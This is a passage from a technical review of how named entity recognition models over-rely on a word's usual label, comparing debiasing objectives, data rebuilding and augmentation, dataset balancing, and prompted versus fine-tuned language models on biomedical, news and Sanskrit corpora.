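The four names that contain common English words gained 10 to 19 points, and the other five gained 1 to 6. We would expect this pattern if the method weakens misleading label counts but does little for unfamiliar word forms. "Tongue" and "association" probably had the label O nearly everywhere in training, whereas "bejel" had no label for the model to unlearn. But the comparison favours the debiased model, because Kim and Kang chose the eight diseases from the original model's failures and the lenient scoring ignores false names.

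### Correcting the bias-only model

*Regularization for Long Named Entity Recognition* (Jeong and Kang, 2021) keeps the product of experts but replaces the label shares. Its method, RegLER, makes three changes.

The first change is to count labels for pieces of words. "Latent" never occurs in the training portion of JNLPBA, a corpus of gene and protein names, so a word-level count gives no label frequencies for it. The tokenizer splits it into "Late" and "nt", and "Late" always has the label O in training. Once the bias-only model accounts for that association, the main model relies less on it. In one reported example, the labeller then finds all of "Latent BHRF1 transcripts", while a version without piece-level counts misses "Latent".

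The second change corrects for the frequency of O. In NCBI-disease, there are about 15 O tokens for every token inside a name, so even an uninformative word has a share of about 94% for O. RegLER uses pointwise mutual information, which compares a label's share for one token with its share overall. After normalisation, and ignoring the smoothing of rare counts, this gives

*b*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*).

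A word with average label shares now gets the same *b* for every label, so it trains the main model just as it would without debiasing. The next table extends the earlier calculation to this version, assuming O covers 94% of tokens and B and I cover 3% each. It again shows the size of the gradient on the correct label for an untrained main model.

| Word's shares and correct label | Ordinary training | Plain product of experts | With the correction |
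|---|---|---|---|
| 98% O, labelled O | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 98% O, labelled B | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 98% I, labelled I | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Jeong and Kang describe the correction as a way to stop easy O tokens from dominating training. It does reduce their influence compared with ordinary training, but the plain product of experts reduces it far more, and the correction restores much of that lost influence. This may be why RegLER avoids the fall in F1 that Kim and Kang saw, since a model needs O examples to learn what is not a name.

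The third change weakens the bias-only model for words in long names. RegLER divides the bias-only scores by a temperature of 1 + *λL*, where *L* is the length of the name and *λ* is a small constant. A higher temperature makes *b* more even, so the main model learns more from the usual labels of these words.

On NCBI-disease, RegLER had higher recall and F1 than both ordinary training and the plain product of experts (labelled "bias product" in the table).

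| Method | Seen name | New name, known concept | New concept | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 95.5 | 80.8 | 83.5 | 88.3 |
| BioBERT with bias product | 93.9 | 81.1 | 84.1 | 88.1 |
| BioBERT with RegLER | 95.7 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 89.0 |

The three-point gain on new concepts amounts to only two or three mentions, because the test set contains just 81 mentions of new concepts by Kim and Kang's count. The gains elsewhere are more convincing. Across several encoders and their three main datasets, Jeong and Kang report average gains over ordinary training of 1.3 points on new names for known concepts, 1.4 on new concepts and 0.5 in F1. RegLER also helped outside biomedicine. It raised BERT's recall on unseen names in CoNLL-2003 from 88.0% to 89.1%, and its F1 on WNUT-2017 from 45.1 to 47.8.

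It is harder to say which of the three changes is responsible. With a larger encoder on NCBI-disease, piece-level counts alone slightly lowered recall on both kinds of unseen name. On BC5CDR chemicals, each change alone slightly lowered recall on both kinds, while the full method beat the plain bias product by 0.8 points on new names for known concepts and 0.2 on new concepts. The evidence for length smoothing is also weak. On names of eight or more words in a gene corpus, F1 varied between 71.1 and 73.1 as Jeong and Kang increased *λ*, with a peak in the middle of the range and no steady trend.

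Another version let the main model learn how much weight to give *b* for each token. It improved recall on seen names but made generalisation worse. A main model that can learn to ignore the bias-only model can go back to learning the usual labels itself.

### Making the name unreliable

Both versions of product of experts need label counts. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, which introduced the NRB test set of names in unusual roles, describes a method that works without them. Ghaddar and colleagues perturb the model's input to make a name a less reliable clue to its type.

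During training, the method considers each name with at least three ordinary words directly before or after it. With a probability of 0.8, it picks a false type at random, such as "person" for "New York", and adds a vector for the switch from location to person to the input representation of "New York". There is one such vector for each ordered pair of types, so four types need 4 × 3 = 12. The model then makes two sets of predictions, and training minimises two losses:

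- *L*true is the usual cross-entropy loss on the correct labels. It trains the labeller to answer "location" despite the added vector.
- *L*noisy is the cross-entropy loss on the false types. It adjusts only the added vectors and an extra output layer, so that the vectors come to resemble evidence for the false type.

The more strongly the added vectors push the labeller towards the wrong type, the more it has to rely on the surrounding words. The vectors are not added at test time.

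For BERT-large trained on CoNLL-2003, this method raised F1 on NRB from 75.6 to 86.1, which removes more than 40% of the errors. Training on OntoNotes gave almost the same improvement, from 75.4 to 85.8. Scores on the ordinary test sets changed by no more than 0.2 points. On the control set, where the same names have their usual types, the CoNLL-2003 model's score fell from 98.6 to 98.3. Combining the method with masked names in the training data and a partly frozen encoder raised the NRB scores to 89.7 and 88.8.

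Two other results support the claim that the model makes more use of context. When Ghaddar and colleagues shuffled the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set regardless of type, the new training raised F1 from 25.5 to 32.0. It also left fewer attention heads in BERT's top layers pointing mainly at the name. The gains were smaller on versions of NRB translated into seven other languages, between 1.8 and 5.9 points for fine-tuned models. The English result may be partly due to the training resembling the test, since NRB also consists of names with strong clues in the nearest few words.

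The adversarial method addresses different errors from product of experts, though it seems to avoid that method's drawback. The adversarial method replaces one entity type with another and never turns a name into O or an O word into a name. A corpus that marks only diseases has no other type to switch to, so the number of vectors is 1 × 0 = 0. The method as published therefore can't correct the errors on "acute encephalopathy" or "epithelial defects", where the model has to decide whether a word belongs to a name and where the name starts.

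### When agreement with the usual label helps

The methods so far loosen the link between a word or name and its usual label. Jeong and Kang (2022), in *Enhancing Label Consistency on Document-level Named Entity Recognition*, instead try to make labels more consistent. They focus on modifiers such as "hereditary" and "primary", which are only sometimes part of a disease name. A labeller may mark "colorectal cancer" correctly in one sentence and get its boundaries wrong in the next. In their analysis, 64% of the errors made by models trained on whole documents involved modifiers.

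Their method, ConNER, gives the encoder a whole abstract and produces a draft label for each token. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the draft probabilities and refines tokens whose entropy is above a threshold, usually 0.3. For the refinement, a second network reads the words of a name in both directions and predicts their labels jointly, and ConNER adds its output to the draft. The training objective is

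*L* = *L*class + 0.1 *L*label + 0.001 *L*distill.

The first two terms are cross-entropy losses for the final prediction and the second network. The third penalises disagreement between the two sets of probabilities. The table compares ConNER with BioLM, the biomedical encoder it builds on. AnatEM is labelled for parts of the body and Gellus for cell lines.

| Dataset | BioLM, one sentence at a time | BioLM, whole document | ConNER |
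|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-disease | 88.3 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| BC5CDR, both types | 89.5 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| AnatEM | 74.9 | 80.3 | 83.5 |
| Gellus | 55.9 | 56.9 | 63.4 |

Jeong and Kang highlight ConNER's improvements of 7.5 and 8.6 points over the sentence-level model. On AnatEM, most of the gain came from giving the model the whole document, and the new objective added 3.2 points. On Gellus, the objective added 6.5 points, but that corpus has only 650 annotated names, and an older network still scores much higher, at 75.6. Removing either extra term from the loss eliminated most of the gain on every dataset, so the two terms seem to work only together.

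ConNER and product of experts look like opposite remedies, and the right choice depends on whether label shares change between training and test data. In NCBI-disease, the shares hardly change for most of the modifiers that Jeong and Kang list. "Inherited" is part of a name in 58% of its training uses and 55% of its test uses, and "genetic" in 79% and 81%. The associations in the training data still hold for these words, so if a model labels them erratically, making it more consistent is the right aim. Jeong and Kang also count as a success that ConNER labels "surgical" as part of a name, as annotators did in 92.3% of the word's training uses. In text where "surgical" was usually outside names, the same behaviour would be an example of the shortcut.

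As this account would predict, ConNER failed on "mesorectum" and "margin", which Jeong and Kang say never occur in the training data, so agreement with earlier labels cannot help. A developer choosing between the two approaches could label a small sample of the new text by hand and compare its label shares with those in the training data. If the shares match, making the model rely less on usual labels will probably lower its accuracy.

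Consistency within a document, unlike consistency with the training data, can work against the shortcut. In an article about the rugby player Kenny Bromwich, "Bromwich" nearly always refers to a person, however it was labelled in training. If the context in one sentence makes this clear, it could determine the label in the others. ConNER has access to such evidence because its input is the whole abstract, but no term in its loss compares different occurrences of the same name.

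### Newer methods for whole texts

The four methods above date from 2021 and 2022, and their authors tested them on encoders of that period. More recent research on training objectives has concentrated on tasks with one label per text or pair of texts. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a small model and treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority, on the assumption that a weak model relies on shortcuts. When the main model processes a majority example *i*, they mix its vector with that of a random minority example *j* that has the same label:

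*z* = (1 − *λ*) *f*(*x*ᵢ) + *λ* *f*(*x*ⱼ).

Here *f* is the encoder, and *λ* is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always has the larger weight. Since both examples have the same label, the mixture keeps it, but the shortcut becomes a weaker clue to the label. The next table compares the method with product of experts on natural language inference, fact checking and paraphrase detection. The hard test sets contain examples where the usual shortcuts fail, and the last column shows how easily a probe can extract word overlap, one of these shortcuts, from the vectors.

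| Training method | Ordinary test accuracy | Hard test accuracy | Extractability of word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 50.7% | 2.9 |
| Product of experts | 86.5% | 61.0% | 3.9 |
| Interpolated learning | 87.4% | 67.1% | 2.7 |

Product of experts made the model rely less on the shortcut but left the shortcut easier to find in the vectors. Korakakis and colleagues see this as a flaw of earlier methods, which mostly change the classifier on top of the encoder. Their own method scores 2.7 on this measure, slightly better than the 2.9 of ordinary training, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Making the shortcut harder to find may not be desirable for a sequence labeller, because the vector has to identify the word for the model to label it well.

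They did not try interpolated learning on token labels. Adapting it would be easier in one respect, because label counts are enough to find the tokens with an unusual label, without a small model. But single-label words have no minority examples, so the method would have to mix in vectors from other words, which could blur the boundaries of names.

Invariant risk minimisation uses a different source of information. It divides the training data into environments, such as news and weblogs, and looks for a predictor that is optimal in all of them at once. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, use the standard practical version, which minimises

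Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + *λ* ‖∇*w* *R*ₑ(*w*Φ)‖²], evaluated at *w* = 1.

*R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, Φ is the model's scores, and *w* is a number that multiplies them. If rescaling the scores would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero, which adds to the penalty. If a shortcut is right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, a model that relies on it will be too confident in the first or not confident enough in the second. The model can reduce the penalty by relying on features that are equally reliable in both.

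Grunenwald and colleagues tested this on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, creating a shortcut in three different ways for each. When they reversed the shortcut in the test data, the method beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On test data like the training data, it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The conditions favoured the method, because the researchers built the environments so that the shortcut's reliability differed between them, and trained only a linear classifier on a frozen encoder. They note that the benefit was small in an earlier study that used the natural genres of an inference dataset as environments.

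Their work doesn't test this method on token labels either, but it suits the problem in one way. Comparing label counts from several sources can separate facts about words from the habits of a single corpus's writers, provided the share for "Jordan" varies between sources and the share for "the" doesn't. The penalty can detect such a difference only if the word occurs often enough in each source and its label shares differ between them. If "encephalopathy" is always the first word of a disease name in every source, the association looks stable, and the penalty doesn't discourage the model from relying on it.

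## Remedies that change the training data

No training objective can teach a labeller a use of a word that its training data doesn't contain. If "encephalopathy" never follows "acute" inside a disease name, we have to add a sentence where it does. Changing the data can also balance a word's skewed label counts. In the made-up "Jordan" corpus, we could delete 800 of the 900 person uses or add 800 place uses to the existing 100. If the mix of contexts within each use stays the same, either change has the same effect on a well-trained labeller as product of experts.

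Deleting sentences also deletes their contexts, and someone has to write and label any new sentences. Most researchers have avoided both problems by recombining the names and contexts already in a dataset.

### Rebuilding a dataset from its own parts

In a 2023 study, Ma and colleagues measured how much each name and each context reveals about the name's type, then used these measurements to rebuild CoNLL-2003 and ACE2005 in three ways. They don't print any of the rebuilt sentences, so the pairs below are illustrations based on sentences they quote.

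| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More examples with easier contexts | China and Russia have become important mutual trade partners | (a different sentence) Mr. Apple and I did the other night on ABC's Nightline |
| Harder names | China and Russia have become important mutual trade partners | China and Jordan have become important mutual trade partners |
| Clearer contexts | America is playing a trick on us, he says | China and America have become important mutual trade partners |

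BERT was trained on sets of 1,000 examples, with the share of examples that have easier contexts raised from 0% to 90%. F1 on the ordinary test set kept falling as the share grew. On the two modified test sets, where the names are either unseen or of a different type, F1 generally rose and then fell. The best balance was between 10% and 30% for CoNLL-2003, where the natural share is 8%, and between 20% and 40% for ACE2005, where it is 15%.

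Gradient starvation would explain the rise, since a hard name leaves the model with a large loss until it learns to use the context. Ma and colleagues attribute the fall to poorer generalisation overall. Because the total number of examples is fixed, each example with a hard name replaces one with an ordinary name, and the model learns from ordinary names what names look like. This knowledge also helps with unseen names, just as a person who has never seen "Bazemore" can tell that it looks like a surname.

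Too many hard names can also teach the model a false pattern. In the CoNLL-2003 examples with easier contexts, the name provides −1.01 bits on average, so it is evidence against the correct type. In the other examples it provides about 1.9 bits. These averages cancel when the examples with easier contexts make up about 65% of the total, and above that share names would mislead more than they help. Relying less on names should help on the test set with switched types, but F1 eventually fell there too, probably because the model had become worse at finding names.

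### What harder names and clearer contexts cost

For the other two changes, harder names and clearer contexts, Ma and colleagues started from the full training sets. They added harder names by putting them into copies of existing sentences, either in any context or only in clear ones. They also tried replacing easy names with harder ones, which keeps the dataset the same size. To make contexts clearer, they deleted some contexts, chosen at random or from the unclear ones, and replaced them with clear contexts from the rest of the data.

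They compared these procedures with simple name replacement and with MINER, a 2022 method. Simple name replacement adds copies of sentences in which the names are replaced with similar or misspelt ones. MINER also switches names, and it adds a loss term that compares the model's vectors for different examples. The table shows BERT's F1, averaged over three runs. The percentages are of all names or all contexts in the dataset.

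| Training data or method | CoNLL-2003 ordinary | CoNLL-2003 unseen names | CoNLL-2003 switched types | ACE2005 ordinary | ACE2005 unseen names | ACE2005 switched types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 91.18 | 70.89 | 44.48 | 87.48 | 79.80 | 44.84 |
| Simple name replacement | 90.52 | 73.45 | 46.39 | 87.16 | 80.99 | 44.58 |
| MINER | 90.98 | 76.89 | 49.97 | 87.41 | 79.23 | 45.45 |
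| Harder names added in any context, 40% | 90.42 | 76.03 | 47.72 | 87.54 | 81.64 | 48.28 |
| Harder names added in clear contexts, 20% | 91.19 | 75.84 | 48.45 | 87.43 | 82.18 | 48.76 |
| Harder names added in clear contexts, 40% | 90.55 | 77.11 | 48.92 | 87.11 | 82.32 | 49.97 |
| Easy names replaced outright, 40% | 90.42 | 77.34 | 48.07 | 86.97 | 82.17 | 48.41 |
| Random contexts replaced, 40% | 90.43 | 76.69 | 50.20 | 86.87 | 81.21 | 45.26 |
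| Unclear contexts replaced, 40% | 89.72 | 78.41 | 55.70 | 86.48 | 82.01 | 47.78 |
| MINER with harder names in clear contexts, 40% | 90.71 | 79.85 | 53.42 | 87.01 | 80.75 | 49.87 |
| MINER with unclear contexts replaced, 40% | 90.18 | 79.69 | 56.03 | 87.13 | 80.16 | 48.72 |

On CoNLL-2003, replacing unclear contexts raised F1 by 7.5 points on unseen names and 11.2 on switched types, but lowered it by 1.5 points on the ordinary test set. If F1 on a mixture of texts is roughly the average of the scores on its parts, the change raises overall F1 when more than about 16% of the new text resembles the set with unseen names, or about 12% resembles the set with switched types.

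A smaller change, adding harder names in clear contexts at a rate of 20%, left both ordinary scores practically unchanged. On CoNLL-2003, it added 5.0 points on unseen names and 4.0 on switched types. On ACE2005, harder names helped more with switched types than clearer contexts did, so the best procedure for one dataset may not be the best for another.

Simple name replacement achieved much less, probably because a similar name seldom contradicts the model's existing predictions. Ma and colleagues got slightly better results with BERT on CoNLL-2003 without changing the data, by first training the classifier on a frozen encoder and then fine-tuning both. This method scored 73.89 on unseen names and 48.32 on switched types.

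Ma and colleagues argue that rebuilt data complements methods like MINER. On CoNLL-2003, combining MINER with harder names worked better on both modified sets than either did alone. But with clearer contexts, MINER added only 0.3 points on switched types. On ACE2005, adding MINER to the rebuilt data made BERT worse on unseen names. RoBERTa-large gained more consistently from the combination.

The measurements require training two extra models, but developers may not have to repeat them for every labeller. When unclear contexts in the CoNLL-2003 training data were replaced using measurements from BERT, RoBERTa-large's scores rose from 72.5 to 79.6 on unseen names and from 50.0 to 59.8 on switched types.

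The large effect of clearer contexts is surprising, because putting an easy name in a clear context makes the two equally informative, and adding equally informative examples to CoNLL-2003 had barely helped. The procedure may work because it also removes unclear contexts, which train a model to rely on the name more than the sentence. It may also help that the procedure reuses the clear contexts with many different names, so contexts repeat more than names do. This would reverse the effect Lin and colleagues suspected, in which repeated names lead a model to underuse context. Replacing random contexts also repeats the clear ones, and it added 5.7 points on switched types, so repetition can explain at most about half of the 11.2-point gain.

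### Filtering out what the model gets wrong

An older method also recombines names and contexts, but selects the new sentences in nearly the opposite way. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Generator*, describe it as counterfactual augmentation, meaning that each new sentence shows how a real one would look if one part of it had been different. The method has three steps:

1. Collect the names of each type from the training data.
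2. Replace a name in a training sentence with a random name of the same type. In a hospital record, for example, "papillary adenocarcinoma" becomes "cataract".
3. Run a model trained on the original data on the new sentence, and keep the sentence only if the model recognises the new name.

The last step is a filter meant to remove implausible sentences. In a travel text that praises the canyons and wildflowers of Mount Rainier National Park, the filter accepted "Fraser Island" as a replacement for the park's name but rejected "Kiyomizu Temple", which has no canyons.

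Zeng and colleagues tested an older network and BERT on three Chinese datasets, with 100 to 500 training examples. Augmentation raised F1 by an average of 8.7 points on one set of medical records, 5.2 on another and 4.4 on general text with ten types of name. The 8.7 is uncertain because BERT's results with 400 and 500 examples are identical for the two medical datasets. Without those results, the average would be 9.9. The scoring was also lenient, since it accepted names with partly wrong boundaries.

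The test data came from the same sources as the training data, so these gains don't show that the models relied less on the shortcut. Zeng and colleagues' measurements suggest the models relied on it more. Before augmentation, blanking out the names in the first medical test set lowered BERT's F1 by 71 points, while blanking out the contexts lowered it by 21. In most of their experiments, augmentation widened this difference.

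The filter may contribute to this. If a model labels "Jordan" as a person in every sentence, the filter discards new sentences where "Jordan" is a place and keeps those where it is a person. The training data becomes more skewed and loses the examples that would have produced the largest gradients. Ma and colleagues deliberately looked for such examples.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations lie more in contexts than in names. This may be true when the new text resembles the training text and a name's usual type is nearly always right, but it is weak evidence about text in which names change roles. They also advise against the method for more than 500 training examples, because it then produces so many near-copies that a labeller with a conditional random field may fail to train properly.

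### Sentences written by language models

Zeng et al. and Ma et al. both move whole names between sentences, so "encephalopathy" is still always the first word of a name and "epithelial" is still never part of one. These methods can correct a name's type, but not the boundary errors that Kim and Kang found. Kim and Kang's invented names, such as "IST-5", improved recall on "COVID-19", which suggests that writing new names is worthwhile. A language model could write names such as "acute encephalopathy" and put them in suitable sentences.

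Recent work has used language models to replace names and paraphrase sentences. *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation* (2025) compares random replacement with a version in which Llama 3, given three examples, replaces the names with similar ones. *PANER* (2025) keeps the number of original sentences small and adds paraphrases to vary the context. A set of 100 sentences with 200 paraphrases gave much better results than duplicating sentences.

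*When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate entirely new sentences in Hausa and Fongbe, with a label for every token. The prompt contains five real examples, and the software discards any output in the wrong format. This check can't detect wrong labels, so if Gemini favours a word's usual label, a labeller trained on its output may learn the same bias.

The quality of augmented data is a recurring problem in specialist text. *Named Entity Recognition in COVID-19 tweets with Entity Knowledge Augmentation* (2025) reports that an earlier method based on a language model often produced names that were vague or didn't fit the sentence. Kang, Namgoong and colleagues (2026), in *R-GDA*, describe another method that breaks sentences into abstract parts and can produce name types that don't exist in the dataset.

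Most of this work aims to make up for scarce labelled data. Breaking the link between a word and its usual label requires more precise edits, which change the correct label and as little else as possible. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), language models have difficulty finding the words that determine the label and writing good text once those words change. In June 2026, *CoCoGEC* observed that research on such edits had concentrated on classification and paid much less attention to tasks with structured outputs, which include sequence labelling.

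When a label belongs to particular words, a language model can write a sentence that expresses the label but applies it to the wrong words. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) gives an example from relation extraction, the task of finding how two things in a sentence are related. The model was supposed to write a sentence in which "painters" were the origin of "charcoal", but it wrote one in which the charcoal came from "beech and vine". In NER, a similar mistake would attach a correct label to the wrong token.

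Even in classification, results are still mixed despite better language models. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), training on counterfactual texts generally made models more robust on SIB200, a topic classification dataset, but less robust on the English part of XNLI, a natural language inference dataset.

### Giving the model more of the text

Sometimes a sentence doesn't contain enough evidence to determine a word's label. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, people who saw only the sentence often guessed the wrong type for a hidden word. Neighbouring sentences may contain the missing evidence. Fu and colleagues tested this in 2020 by joining up to ten consecutive sentences into one input for BERT, in both training and testing.

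Adding more neighbouring text to the input raised F1 on weblogs from 66.35 to 76.42 without any new labels. F1 also rose on the other OntoNotes texts and CoNLL-2003, but not on tweets. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the tweets being unrelated, so a tweet's neighbours contain nothing useful about its names.

In all five datasets that improved, names with low label consistency gained the most. Training labels help least with these names, so the result is consistent with the extra text supplying the missing evidence. However, many of these names are unseen in training, and the extra text may have helped with those more than with names that had changed roles. Longer inputs didn't help with long names, and made results on them worse in three of the five datasets.

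Part of the gain may come from joining sentences, whatever their content, because this spreads names over more positions in the input and could weaken the position bias that Ben Amor and colleagues found. A control with unrelated sentences would show how much this contributes. In Jeong and Kang's experiments, reading whole abstracts helped much more with body parts than with diseases, so the benefit seems to depend on how much information the rest of a document contains about its names.

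### The argument against balancing

Gardner and colleagues held that no single word should reveal the label. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept that any word can mislead a model. But they argue that balancing the data can't remove all spurious correlations, and that removing them all would be undesirable.

One example has four training texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the data is balanced for single words. A model could learn what "not" does, but it could also memorise the four pairs. If it memorises them, it will call "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

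Balancing how often a name takes each label can lead a model to use a shortcut in the context instead. Suppose that "Jordan" is a person in half of its training uses and a place in the other half, and that "in" comes before it whenever it is a place and never when it is a person. A model that only checks for "in" will label every training use correctly, but it will label the person in "the fans believe in Jordan" as a place.

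Balancing pairs of words as well as single words may destroy information that the model needs. Schwartz and Stanovsky give the example of the XOR function, in which only the pair of values predicts the label. If each pair occurred equally often with both labels, no model could learn the function. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't know whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and still leave enough signal.

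They also doubt that we should look for it, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves things out. Asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was, a person would have answered "Joe Biden". The right answer changes if the question is about 2019, or about a season of *The West Wing*. A model trained on data in which every name was equally likely would handle those cases no better and would lose the sensible default.

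The experiments on names support the point that a name's usual type is a useful default. A labeller that can't use it loses evidence that is right most of the time. People in Agarwal and colleagues' study did far better when they saw only the word than when they saw only the sentence with the word hidden. In Ma and colleagues' rebuilt datasets, ordinary F1 fell steadily as examples with easier contexts replaced others.

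Those same experiments could miss a shortcut that has moved from names to contexts. Ma and colleagues' modified test sets put new names in the original test sentences, so a context pattern peculiar to the source, such as the layout of CoNLL-2003's sports results, still works. Training on more clear contexts could strengthen such patterns, which would look like greater robustness on these tests. Testing the rebuilt models on Wikipedia, or on the NRB set of names in unusual roles, would show how much of the 11-point gain remains when the source changes.

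Balancing can still be useful, and Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that it can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. Adding harder names in clear contexts at a rate of 20% did this with almost no downside, and names remained informative. *When More is Less* (2023) reports similarly mixed results for medical data from several hospitals. Balancing how common a disease was in each hospital's data often improved models, but not always. It helped more consistently when the researchers kept the amount of training data the same, so some of the failures came from discarding examples.

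Instead of balancing, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend richer contexts, which the gains from longer inputs support. They also suggest letting a model abstain when the text is ambiguous. For example, "Jordan" in "a letter from Jordan" could be a person or a country if nothing else in the text mentions Jordan. Abstaining works only if the model can detect the ambiguity. They gave RoBERTa-large a sentence saying that a film, to the writer's "great surprise", was not what the writer had expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, so a rule that withheld only low-confidence answers would not have withheld this one.

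## Language models that label text from a prompt

The labellers described so far learned from labelled sentences, usually thousands. A large language model can do the same task from a prompt, a written instruction to find names of the listed types in a text. Researchers call this zero-shot labelling if the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot labelling if it contains some. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't learn from Kim and Kang's corpus that "encephalopathy" always has the label B.

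A prompted language model may still favour a word's usual role, for several reasons. If "Jordan" is mostly a country in the pretraining text, the model may be more likely to label it as one. If an example in the prompt labels the word, the model may copy that label. Developers may also have trained the model on labelled names before releasing it, in which case it has learned label counts from that data.

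### Seen and unseen names in a Sanskrit epic

The closest test of the token-label shortcut in recent language models is *Padārtha*, in which Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026) sorted 108,335 mentions of names in the epic *Mahābhārata* into 18 types, such as gods, sages and mythical places. They picked 5,000 test verses, favouring those with rare names, and about half of the test mentions never occur in the training data. They fine-tuned MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages, and two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 12B. They also prompted both language models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash with five labelled examples for each verse. The table shows scores with the 18 types merged into five.

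| Labeller | Recall, seen names | Recall, unseen names | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 24.0% | 79.8% | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 25.1% | 79.4% | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 30.4% | 17.8% | 17.9% | 20.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 62.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B, prompted | 59.3% | 26.5% | 48.0% | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3% | 67.2% | 66.3% | 71.1 |

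Fine-tuning raised Gemma's recall by 18 points on names seen in training but by less than one point on unseen names. For Qwen, the gains were 51 and 7 points. Most of the extra names the models found after fine-tuning were therefore names from the training data, though fine-tuning also made their predictions much more precise. The comparison is rough because the prompted models found the names first and then classified them, while the fine-tuned models did both at once.

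Even without fine-tuning, Gemma's recall was 33 points lower on unseen names than on seen ones. This may be partly because the software chose examples similar to the test verse, so the prompt could contain a seen name with its label. Seen names are also likely to be more common, and so to have appeared more often in pretraining.

Sarkar and colleagues also looked at 1,227 test mentions whose correct type differs from the string's usual type. With all 18 types, the three fine-tuned models gave 27% to 33% of these mentions a wrong type, at least as many as they labelled correctly. Their recall on seen names overall was 68% to 75%. Fine-tuned language models from 2024 to 2026 thus have much the same weakness as BERT. However, as with label consistency, even a model that used context perfectly would do worse on such mentions. With 18 types, a wrong answer also need not be the string's usual type.

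Measured V-information suggests that context should have been useful. For the average test mention, the context was informative about the type, while the name alone was worse than no input. Ma and colleagues found names more informative than context in all six of their datasets. The difference is probably due to the many rare names in the Sanskrit test set.

Gemini's recall of 67% on unseen names may come from knowledge of the epic rather than better use of context. The unseen names are missing from the labelled training data, but the *Mahābhārata* is freely available, and Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's pretraining data may have included it. Replacing the names with invented ones would show how much of Gemini's advantage depends on recognising them.

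### Comparisons with fine-tuned taggers

Fine-tuned encoders did better than prompted models in two other recent comparisons. *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tests both on Marathi, and *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* tests both on Nepali tweets. The next table shows their results alongside those for Sanskrit.

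| Text | Fine-tuned model | F1 | Prompted model | Examples in prompt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | MahaBERT | 91 | Gemini | 0 | 69 |
| Nepali tweets | DistilBERT | 80.8 | Gemma 4 26B | 40 | 74.1 |
| Sanskrit verse | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 71.1 |

The prompted model did better only on the Sanskrit test set, which is weighted towards rare names. The Marathi paper attributes the encoder's advantage to what it learned from the training data, including the label distributions. That helps when the test text has similar distributions, so we can't infer from the 22-point gap which model would do better after a shift.

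The Nepali study also compared the models on its hard test set, the 214 tweets for which DistilBERT's predictions were uncertain. Gemma scored 65.0 on these and DistilBERT 63.2. This is weak evidence that prompted models handle difficult names better, because choosing the tweets this way puts DistilBERT at a disadvantage and the study picked Gemma's prompt from 16 versions by their scores on the same tweets. The same prompt scored 67.7 when Gemma labelled only the hard tweets, and *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* does not explain the difference. Sending the hard tweets to Gemma and leaving the rest to DistilBERT raised the overall F1 from 80.8 to 81.8.

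The choice of examples had a larger effect. Gemma's F1 on the hard tweets was about 58 with no examples, 63 with 40 random ones and 68 with the 40 most similar ones from the training set. Similar tweets are more likely to mention the same names, so part of the gain may come from copying those names' labels. If so, the model is using the prompt as a small lookup table and will be wrong whenever a name's role has changed. Leaving out every example that shares a name with the test tweet would measure how much of the gain comes from copying.

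Developers can also fine-tune a large language model rather than prompt it, which often gives the best scores on text similar to the training data. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), all eight fine-tuned language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat two fine-tuned BERT models. Under relaxed scoring, their F1 was 4.8 to 7.9 points above one BERT model's, while a model with 1.8 billion parameters scored slightly below both. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports an F1 of 93.9 on CoNLL-2003 for a fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, about a point above Ghaddar and colleagues' result for BERT-large. But fine-tuning exposes the model to label counts again, and the Sanskrit results suggest that size alone does not stop it from relying on them.

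### Labelled data behind "zero-shot" results

A model described as zero-shot may have learned label counts too. In zero-shot NER, the model is supposed to find types of name it was not trained on. Developers could easily check this when they trained on hand-labelled datasets such as OntoNotes, which has 18 types, but many now use synthetic datasets that cover far more. *Familiarity* (2024) found that the types in these datasets increasingly overlap with those in the test sets. Average F1 on seven benchmarks rose over the same period, so some of the apparent progress may come from training on the types being tested.

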